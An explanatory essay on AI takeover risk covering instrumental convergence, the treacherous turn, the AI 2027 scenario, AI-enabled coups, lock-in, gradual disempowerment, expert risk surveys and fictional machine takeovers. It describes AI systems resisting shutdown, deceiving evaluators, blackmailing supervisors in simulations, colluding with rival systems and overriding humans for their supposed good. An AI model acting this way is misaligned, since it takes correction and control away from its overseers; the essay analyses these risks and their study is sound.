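The second part of the argument, "instrumental convergence", is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to take some of the same steps. Whether a machine aims to cure cancer or to make paper clips, it will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it will achieve nothing further if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it would then no longer pursue the old one.

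Bostrom illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that nobody had proved or refuted when he wrote. The disaster follows in four steps:

1. More computing power would improve the machine's chance of settling the question.
2. The machine therefore acquires as much hardware as it can.
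3. People would object and might shut it down, so it prevents them from interfering.
4. It turns the solar system into computers, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer.

A machine told to find a proof could cause harm without hating anyone. Telling it to stop when it has a proof may not help, because it could never be completely certain that the proof was correct. If nothing else mattered to it, it would use up another planet to raise its confidence from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. A goal with built-in limits on time and resources would be much safer, if the designers got the limits right.

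No company trains an AI on a single goal of this kind. Language models learn from human writing and usually identify the purpose of a request, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the logic than as a forecast. The logic applies to any system that plans far ahead and gives much more weight to its results than to its methods.

### Why good behaviour may prove little

A machine with a bad goal might behave well while it was weak. Suppose the mathematical machine has a 90% chance of finding its proof if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If it tries to disable the switch and fails, they will shut it down for good.

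| Chance of disabling the switch | Chance of finding the proof if it tries |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 95% | 85.5% |

The machine benefits from resisting only if the attempt is more than 70% likely to work. Otherwise, it cooperates and passes every test of obedience. If its hacking skills are then upgraded, it might resist even though its goal has not changed. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". Only a machine that understands its own situation and can plan around it could behave this way, and early systems could not do that.

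Some relevant behaviour has already appeared, such as the attack on Hugging Face. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) also mentions reports of models that tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown in simulations. These systems evaded restrictions that kept them from completing a task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody has shown that any of them had a lasting goal of its own, and researchers had designed the shutdown simulations to provoke such behaviour.

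A hostile machine would also need a way to overpower humanity, and Geoffrey Hinton suggests persuasion, engineered viruses and cyberattacks. But a machine that killed everyone too early would destroy itself, because people run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. A lasting takeover therefore requires either robots that can keep industry going or people who continue to do the work.

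### The decision that separates the two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI takes over AI research, allows time for those robots. It has a single storyline until autumn 2027, when a fictional American company relies on a system called Agent-4 for nearly all its research. The company's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, but the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

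In the "race" ending, they do. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The government comes to depend on the advice of this successor, which makes a secret bargain with its equally disloyal Chinese counterpart. Robots spread through the economy over the next few years. In 2030, once people are no longer needed, the machines kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

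In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers. They stop its copies from communicating privately, catch them lying and shut the system down. The company returns to an older model and trains successors that reason in readable English, so that people can check their plans. It still builds a superintelligence, but one that obeys the committee, and most people end up safe and rich.

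The two endings differ in whether the owners keep using a system they have good reason to distrust while a competitor is close behind. We can't tell from the story how likely either ending is, because its authors chose what would follow from each decision. Caution works partly because the researchers find the deception in time and need only a few months to fix it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also say they don't recommend everything in the slowdown ending, which leaves a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made.

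### Seizing power with obedient machines

Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of machines that always obeyed its commander would remove this obstacle.

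In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of government could insist on military and administrative AI that is loyal to him personally instead of to the law. A company's engineers could build a secret loyalty into a model, and its later copies would carry that loyalty into the army and the civil service. Or the leaders of one company could keep the best systems to themselves and gain an overwhelming advantage in hacking, strategy or weapons design.

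These routes get easier as developers get better at making AI do what it is told, so solving the takeover problem could make this one worse. Many people in the field think exclusive access is plausible. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

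People who dismiss the risk of a machine takeover often still worry about the concentration of power. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control the information people receive. A government that shaped what everyone read might be able to concentrate power without a coup.

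### Locking in one set of values

A group that took power could also keep it for far longer than any past regime. Dictators grow old, their successors disagree with them and their subordinates plot. AI might remove all three sources of change. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that machines could store a detailed description of a ruler's values without errors, enforce those values, and check that every later machine followed them. They think such a system could last for millions of years or longer.

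Small differences in a regime's yearly risk of falling greatly change how long it is likely to last. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI cut that risk to 0.01%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

Lock-in would be bad even if its founders meant well, because they would almost certainly be wrong about something. If the governments of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal in most of the world. An international agreement could in theory lock in something good, such as a ban on slavery, but its mistakes would be just as hard to correct. The technology is the most speculative part of this argument. No machine has ever had to keep its goals unchanged for even a century, and outside events such as a war between two locked-in powers could end the lock-in.

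### Losing influence without a fight

Human influence could also fade gradually, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the fullest account of this. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can do the work more cheaply, each employer has a reason to replace people, and economies and governments need them less.

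The effect could spread from the economy to the state through taxes. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, so the government has a strong interest in a healthy and educated workforce. If it earned most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead, it would have less reason to invest in its citizens and more reason to please those companies. Some states that depend on oil revenue are already in a similar position. People could still vote, but officials would increasingly rely on AI for advice, and AI systems would produce much of what voters read.

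Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend money lobbying for rules that favour automation, and governments that no longer fear strikes have less reason to refuse. None of this requires one dramatic advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which the widespread use of capable AI leads to the loss of viable jobs, which leaves people unable to afford basic necessities.

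*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lost power. A country with mass unemployment might not stay calm enough to keep building data centres. Voters would also have years to notice the decline and demand a share of the profits, a chance they would not have in a sudden takeover. But each step might seem worth taking at the time, and a country that refused to automate could fall behind one that did.

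### Hanson's crowded economy

Robin Hanson describes another way competition could displace people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that engineers learn to scan human brains and run the copies, which he calls "ems", as software before anyone builds another kind of AI. A million copies of the best lawyer or programmer could then work at the same time.

Copying would drive wages down sharply. If an em's work is worth $50 an hour and its computer costs $2 an hour to run, someone can profit by making another copy. Employers would keep making copies until an hour of work was worth little more than the cost of running the computer. Biological workers, who need food and houses, couldn't compete at that price. Hanson expects people who own shares or land to live comfortably on the returns from an economy that doubles every month or so. Anyone who owns nothing would depend on charity or the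 state.

In Hanson's scenario, most ems (computer emulations of human brains) would work for most of their waking hours, and many would exist for only a few hours to do one task. Hanson doesn't consider this a catastrophe. He thinks the ems would be capable and mostly content, as people in poor societies have often been, and that a huge number of lives worth living is a good thing. Bostrom is less optimistic, warning in *Superintelligence* that competition might eventually favour minds that can't enjoy anything, leaving a hugely productive economy with nobody to benefit from it.

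The economic argument seems stronger than the forecast. Scanning a brain in enough detail is far beyond present technology, and AI trained on data has advanced much faster. But an AI is as easy to copy as a brain emulation, so it would put about the same pressure on wages.

### What Vinge feared

Vinge anticipated several of these possibilities in his 1993 paper, where he wrote that the period after the singularity could be "pretty bad". He mentioned the physical extinction of humanity, and cited the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

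He thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to consider how people treat animals. A superhuman society would still have uses for human-level minds, as components in larger minds or in machines. Some of these might resemble people and be the nearest thing to humans left, but be so single-minded that they would have been put in a mental hospital in his day.

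Vinge doubted that confinement would work. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers could spend years of his own time devising advice that seemed helpful but would free him. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. Like Good, he expected competition between countries to defeat any ban.

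He therefore hoped that enhancing people might be a safer route to superhuman intelligence than building separate machines, because the first superhuman minds would at least have begun as human ones. But he also saw a danger in enhancement, because people carry habits from millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than an enhanced person.

### What AI researchers expect

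The longest-running survey on these questions comes from the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The project invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Of the 19,874 people it contacted, 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies.

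In the best-known question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

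A few high answers pull the average above the median. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55%, the median is 10% but the average is 18.2%. The actual median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the average rose less sharply from 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion can make the median jump from one to the other.

The surveys also ask how the long-run effects of human-level AI divide between good and bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports these median answers from the first round:

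| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% |

The figures add up to 80% because each is a separate median. Researchers were clearly more hopeful than fearful, and still were in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that 68% of those surveyed that year thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

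Most researchers worry more about other harms from AI than about extinction. In the latest survey, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers were almost evenly split on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

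### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Between May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

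| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid case, the median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert thought smaller disasters were much more likely, giving a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

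The table gives no overall probability, because that depends on which world we are heading for. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress, superforecasters the most. If they also underestimate how likely the rapid world is, their own figures imply more risk than they think, although underestimating progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the danger.

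### How wording and selection change the numbers

The AI Impacts figure of 10% is often misquoted. The question covers permanent disempowerment, in which everyone might survive, as well as extinction, and it has no deadline. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nevertheless described the figure on TVW as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Hinton made a far more alarming claim with the same number when he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

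Small changes in wording can produce inconsistent forecasts. In 2023, researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. A disaster with one specific cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. AI Impacts assigned people to the versions at random, so no individual gave both answers, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Questions about timing show an even larger effect. In the latest survey, the median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

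Even careful organisations can misstate what they asked experts. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had occurred. The correction appears in a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked an audience at Harvard almost the same question about extinction. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than average.

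The same bias could have affected the AI Impacts results, because nine out of ten people did not reply and concerned researchers may have been keener to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this can't account for the main finding. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. The matching medians are good evidence that activists did not produce the result. They don't rule out other differences between those who replied and those who didn't, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

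The headline figures in the table come from very different questions. The fourth row is from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a median of only 0.38%.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Central answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Harvard audience | Almost the same question | about 50% |
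| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems to contradict all of these. It reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. But the experts could count $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also qualified.

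The experts disagree even after allowing for their different definitions. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 15% chance, by 2031, of an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The risks overlap a good deal, so 85% is too high, but overlap alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

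All these numbers are guesses about something that has never happened, so there are no past cases to test them against. Grace calls them rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. They do refute that claim, but they don't justify treating 10% as a measured risk, the way an insurer treats the risk of fire.

Some specialists became much more alarmed after METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrow of the government within six months. METR's Ajeya Cotra expects that AI systems emerging from the feedback loop could easily overpower humanity. The magazine notes that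 the AI safety community is small and that Christiano's date is an outlier, as most members put such extreme risks a few years away.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the strongest case against these fears in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will matter a great deal, but they compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to rearrange their buildings and working methods before electric motors were much use.

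They distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory and what people let it do. A new model may appear in months, but hospitals, courts and power companies adopt it slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators demand evidence. Society therefore has time to find and fix faults. They expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI, much as workers who once lifted loads by hand now operate cranes.

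Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A brilliant system with no money, equipment or authority can do little harm, and people decide what to give it. A company will normally watch an AI do less important work before putting it in charge of anything important. A system that took instructions as literally as Bostrom's mathematical machine would fail long before anyone gave it control of a factory. For systems that try to misbehave, they recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, including independent monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on access.

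This account is persuasive about hospitals but less so about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, without a regulator's permission. An intelligence explosion could start there while the rest of the economy had hardly changed. Testing is also a weaker safeguard against a system that can tell when people are watching it, since it might pass every trial and misbehave later. And a model that hacks into outside computers gains access that nobody chose to give it.

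Past technologies may be a poor guide to the speed of adoption as well. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees that adoption is hard, noting that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs in which they were invaluable. But he says AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and he sees an even chance that AI will be doing half of office work less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of it.

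The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the *AI 2027* writers agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagree about how likely that is.

They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those organisations failed. They prefer to strengthen defences such as cybersecurity and disease monitoring, which would help no matter who the attacker was. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American government does the opposite and gives the leading company control of its rivals' computing power, so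 that the company can pause without losing its lead.

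## How do The Matrix, I, Robot and other stories depict a machine takeover?

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines win a war against humanity and keep the survivors captive in a simulated world. In *I, Robot* (2004), a computer ordered to protect people concludes they would be safer under its rule. The second story is closer to what researchers fear, because the computer has no malice and only does what its rules seem to require. In both films, people have a much better chance of winning than they probably would against a real superintelligence.

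| | *The Matrix* | *I, Robot* |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' motive | Survival, and later energy | Protecting humanity from itself |
| Means | Trade, then war | A network link to robots that people already own |
| How they keep control | A simulation that captives mistake for real life | A curfew that robots enforce |
| How people resist | Escapees hack the simulation | A detective, a scientist and one independent robot destroy the central computer |

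### War and captivity in *The Matrix*

The Wachowskis' film The Matrix takes place in about 2199, but nearly everyone in it believes the year is 1999. They lie in pods, and cables feed a shared simulation called the Matrix into their brains. Neo, a computer programmer, learns this from Morpheus, who leads a small crew of escapees. Morpheus doesn't know whether people or machines started the war between them, but he knows that people blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power and that the machines then turned to human bodies for energy.

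*The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of animated shorts, tells how the war between humans and machines began. In 2090 a household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who had threatened it, and a mechanic who had come to deactivate it. At its trial it says that it did not want to die. It loses the case, riots follow, and governments try to destroy every robot. The survivors found their own country, Zero One, whose industries outcompete those of other countries. The United Nations refuses to admit the new state, approves a blockade and later attacks it with nuclear weapons, and the machines declare war only after that attack.

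The machines' first motive is survival, and for decades they prefer trade to fighting. But this history comes from their own archive, so it may be biased in favour of the machines, who won the war. When humanity surrenders, the machines' representative signs the terms and then sets off a bomb that destroys New York, which is hard to explain as self-defence.

After the war, the machines need little force because most captives don't know that they are captives. Programs called Agents, which look like government officials, hunt the few who find out. They can take over the body of anyone still connected. Agent Smith tells Morpheus that people rejected the first Matrix, which was a perfect world, so the machines built one with ordinary unhappiness. In the first sequel, Neo discovers that even Zion, the underground city of free humans, is part of the system. The machines let it exist as an outlet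 for people who reject the simulation, and destroy it from time to time.

Neo's resistance starts when he takes a red pill, wakes in his pod and learns that someone who understands the simulation can bend its rules. Outside it, the crew's best weapon is an electromagnetic pulse that disables nearby machines. But Cypher, one of the crew, betrays the others in return for a comfortable life in the Matrix with no memory of the real world, which is roughly the offer that Robert Nozick thought most people would refuse.

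### Could people power the machines?

The human power plant is the weakest part of the film's logic. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts, and nearly all of it leaves the body as heat. The body's electrical signals run on the same food, so they add nothing to the total. Morpheus says that a human body produces more than 25,000 British thermal units of heat, but he doesn't say over what period. At 97 watts, producing that much heat would take about three days.

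The machines would lose most of this energy in turning it into electricity. A heat engine runs on heat flowing from something warm to something cold, and thermodynamics limits how much of that heat it can convert. If the surroundings were at 0°C, an engine running on a body at 37°C could convert at most 12%, or a little under 12 watts per person. If the machines burned the food instead, an ordinary power station, at 40% efficiency, would produce 39 watts. At 12 watts each, supplying the 20 terawatts that humanity uses today would take about 1.7 trillion captives, more than 200 times the present population.

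The captives also need food, and crops don't grow under a black sky. If the machines grew them under lamps, and the crops turned about 1% of the light into food, each captive would need almost 10,000 watts of lighting. Morpheus says that the machines liquefy the dead to feed the living, but the bodies would provide little of the food needed. The archaeologist James Cole estimated in 2017 that an adult man's body contains about 144,000 kilocalories, which would feed one captive for ten weeks, or about 0.3% of a 70-year life.

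Morpheus mentions that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion". A working fusion reactor would make the people unnecessary.

In "Goliath", a short story that Neil Gaiman wrote to accompany The Matrix, the machines use human brains as computers, which is a better idea than the film's. If a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimates, a person would do about 50 times as many calculations per watt as Nvidia's B200 chip, even counting the energy used by the rest of the body. However, nobody knows how to compare a brain's operations with a chip's, and the captives are already using their brains to live their simulated lives.

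The physics matters to the plot because the machines keep billions of people alive mainly for energy. Without that reason, the victorious machines could let them die, and the film would depict the extinction that researchers worry about.

### How VIKI reasons from the Three Laws

The film *I, Robot* takes its title from Isaac Asimov's 1950 story collection, but it began as an unrelated murder mystery called *Hardwired*. In Chicago in 2035, detective Del Spooner investigates the death of Alfred Lanning, who co-founded the company that makes the world's robots. Spooner traces the trouble to VIKI, the company's central computer.

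Every robot in the film is supposed to follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which in slightly shorter form are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The order of the laws matters as much as their content. An owner can't order a robot to attack someone, and a robot must sacrifice itself to save a life. VIKI starts from the second half of the First Law and reasons like this:

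1. Robots must not let people come to harm by failing to act.
2. People fight wars and damage the planet, and if left alone they will eventually cause their own extinction.
3. Leaving them alone would therefore break the First Law.
4. People will order the robots to stop, but the Second Law doesn't require robots to obey an order that conflicts with the First.
5. Some people will resist and get hurt, but fewer than if humanity died out.

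VIKI's second step is a questionable forecast. Her fifth goes beyond Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure any human being, even to save a larger number. The two halves of the law can conflict, and it has no rule for choosing between them. VIKI settles the conflict by replacing "a human being" with "humanity".

That change removes any fixed limit on the harm she can do. Suppose she thinks taking control will reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, she expects to save 80 million lives, so by her reasoning she could kill tens of millions of people to take control. If she also counted future generations, she could justify killing far more.

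Spooner distrusts robots because one made this kind of calculation after a car crash. It rescued him and left a 12-year-old girl to drown because it estimated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had only 11%. The robot's choice maximised the expected number of survivors, but Spooner thinks any decent person would have tried to save the child.

VIKI gains control through an ordinary business decision to replace the company's older robots with a new model, the NS-5, which has a permanent link to her. Once enough NS-5s are in use, they destroy the older robots, confine people to their homes and attack the police. The exception is Sonny, an NS-5 that Lanning built to be able to disobey the Three Laws. Sonny understands VIKI's logic but finds it heartless, and he helps Spooner and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin destroy her by injecting her with tiny machines. The other NS-5s immediately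 return to normal.

*I, Robot* offers an odd lesson in safety, since Sonny, a robot that can break its rules, rescues everyone from imprisonment by robots that can't. Lanning was lucky that Sonny had good judgement, because a robot with worse judgement that could ignore its rules would have been another danger.

### The same reasoning in Asimov's own stories

Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and he called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He compared the Three Laws to the safety features of any good tool, but many of his plots come from the laws' unintended effects. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rushing to rescue workers from radiation that would not hurt the workers but ruins the robots' brains. The engineers remove the part of the First Law that forbids robots to let people come to harm. Calvin, who also appears in these stories, sees that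 a robot could now drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

Asimov had already used VIKI's argument in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four great computers called the Machines manage the world economy in 2052. Stephen Byerley, who leads the world government, notices that they have begun to make small mistakes that hurt people and companies linked to a movement against them. Calvin explains that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so anyone who threatens them threatens humanity. They do a few opponents a little harm and keep their reasons secret, because people would be upset to learn that humans were no longer in charge.

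Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its future, because economic and natural forces it didn't understand always determined it, and that the Machines will at least prevent war. This resembles the hidden guardian in Max Tegmark's list of scenarios. Asimov's Machines and VIKI extend the First Law in the same way, but the Machines act by causing small economic losses, while VIKI uses robot soldiers. The difference is partly that the Machines already run the economy and nobody is trying to take it back by force.

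Asimov later turned the idea into a "Zeroth Law", which overrides the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot called Giskard acts on it by letting Earth slowly become radioactive, which will push people to settle the galaxy. He can't be sure he has made the right choice, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. His friend Daneel secretly guides humanity for thousands of years afterwards. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the law never worked well in practice, because a robot can judge harm to a person, but humanity is an abstraction.

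VIKI lacks Giskard's doubt. A machine that thought it might have misunderstood its instructions would have a reason to let people correct it. Asimov's Machines have a milder form of VIKI's fault, because Byerley can't overrule them even if they are wrong.

### Colossus, Skynet and Samantha

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) may be the most realistic of the older films. The American government gives sole control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The combined system then announces that it will end war and disease under its own rule, and that people will come to love it. It needs no robots, because people have already given it the weapons. Its designer plots against it and fails. In the "race"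 ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems also reach an agreement with each other.

Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), also runs a country's defences. According to the first sequel, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. This part of the story resembles the researchers' argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being shut down. The rest, including the skeletal soldiers and the muscular killer from the future, owes more to the needs of an action film.

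*Her* (2013) has no takeover. A lonely man falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system, then discovers that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Samantha and the other systems grow until human conversation is too slow for them, and then they leave. Nobody dies, and the people left behind are heartbroken but otherwise much as they were. The film resembles Marcus Hutter's "inward" explosion, in which outsiders gradually lose the ability to follow what fast minds are doing.

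### What the films share with the research, and what drama adds

VIKI and Bostrom's mathematical machine both pursue a harmless-sounding goal further than their makers intended and treat their makers' objections as obstacles. VIKI also waits until her robots are everywhere before she acts, which matches Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Real systems, not only robots, are also vulnerable when a single supplier can change the behaviour of millions of machines at once.

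The cause is different, though. VIKI misuses rules that somebody wrote down, while today's AI systems get their goals mostly from training. Better wording would have stopped VIKI, at least for a while, but it would not by itself fix a system that had learned something other than what the words meant.

*The Matrix* has less in common with the research, but its backstory includes a plausible economic stage. The machine nation, Zero One, makes better products than human countries do, and the human economies decline years before the war. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process that doesn't require a war.

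The most obvious human motive these stories give machines is hatred. Agent Smith compares humanity to a virus and complains about its smell. Hatred makes a villain the audience can understand, but a machine could do just as much damage while feeling nothing about people. B1-66ER's wish to live is also a human motive, and a machine could have a reason to resist being switched off without it.

Films also show armies of humanoid robots, which look good on screen and which actors can play. But fighting the police in the streets is a poor way to defeat humanity for a system that could design a virus or persuade people to do its work. Robots would be more useful for keeping the power stations running afterwards.

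The films also tend to give the machines one weak point. In *I, Robot*, destroying VIKI frees every NS-5 at once. A real AI system is software, so it could run in many data centres, and a careful one would have made copies of itself. Shutting down a single computer would help only if people did it before the system spread to others.

Finally, the machines give the heroes time to win. They explain their plans, send opponents one or two at a time and leave key people alive. *Colossus* is the exception. It ends bleakly, with the computer still in control, which is more consistent with the power the story gives it.

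### Why nobody can write a superintelligence

Vinge learned early in his career why fictional superintelligences are so easy to beat. One of his first stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. He proposed a sequel about a person with the same enhancement. The editor John W. Campbell, whom Asimov credited with formulating the Three Laws, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

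Every clever plan in a story has to come from its author. A writer can fake speed by spending a month on a reply that a character gives in a second. She can also say that a machine has cured cancer and not explain how. But if the plot depends on the machine's strategy, that strategy can't be better than one a person could devise, and in a film the audience also has to follow it.

Vinge's own novels avoid the problem. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few travellers emerge from suspended time to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, apparently in a singularity, and they never learn exactly what happened. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds can exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy, so human characters can still affect events elsewhere.

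The limit applies to hopeful stories as well as frightening ones, because a wise fictional machine can't be much wiser than its author. It also means that a film in which people defeat the machines is no evidence that they could do so in reality, since the screenwriters chose the winner and had the losing side make a mistake.

### Do the stories shape what people fear?

Politicians sometimes take films seriously. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his most senior general whether this could really happen, and learned from people who had studied real computers that the problem was worse than he thought. The following year, the inquiry led to the first presidential directive on computer security.

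Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), examined about 300 works and found four common hopes for AI, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | People lose their humanity |
| Freedom from work | Nobody needs people any more |
| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer need one another |
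| Power over enemies | Machines turn against their owners |

*The Matrix* and *I, Robot* belong in the last row of the table, and *Her* belongs in the third. Cave and Dihal argue that the difference between a hope and the corresponding fear is often whether people believe they are in control.

With Kate Coughlan, they described these eight possibilities to a representative sample of the British public. Only longer lives and freedom from work made more people excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots, which is consistent with the influence of films. But the survey can't show that films caused the concern, since people might worry about machines taking their jobs without having seen such a film.

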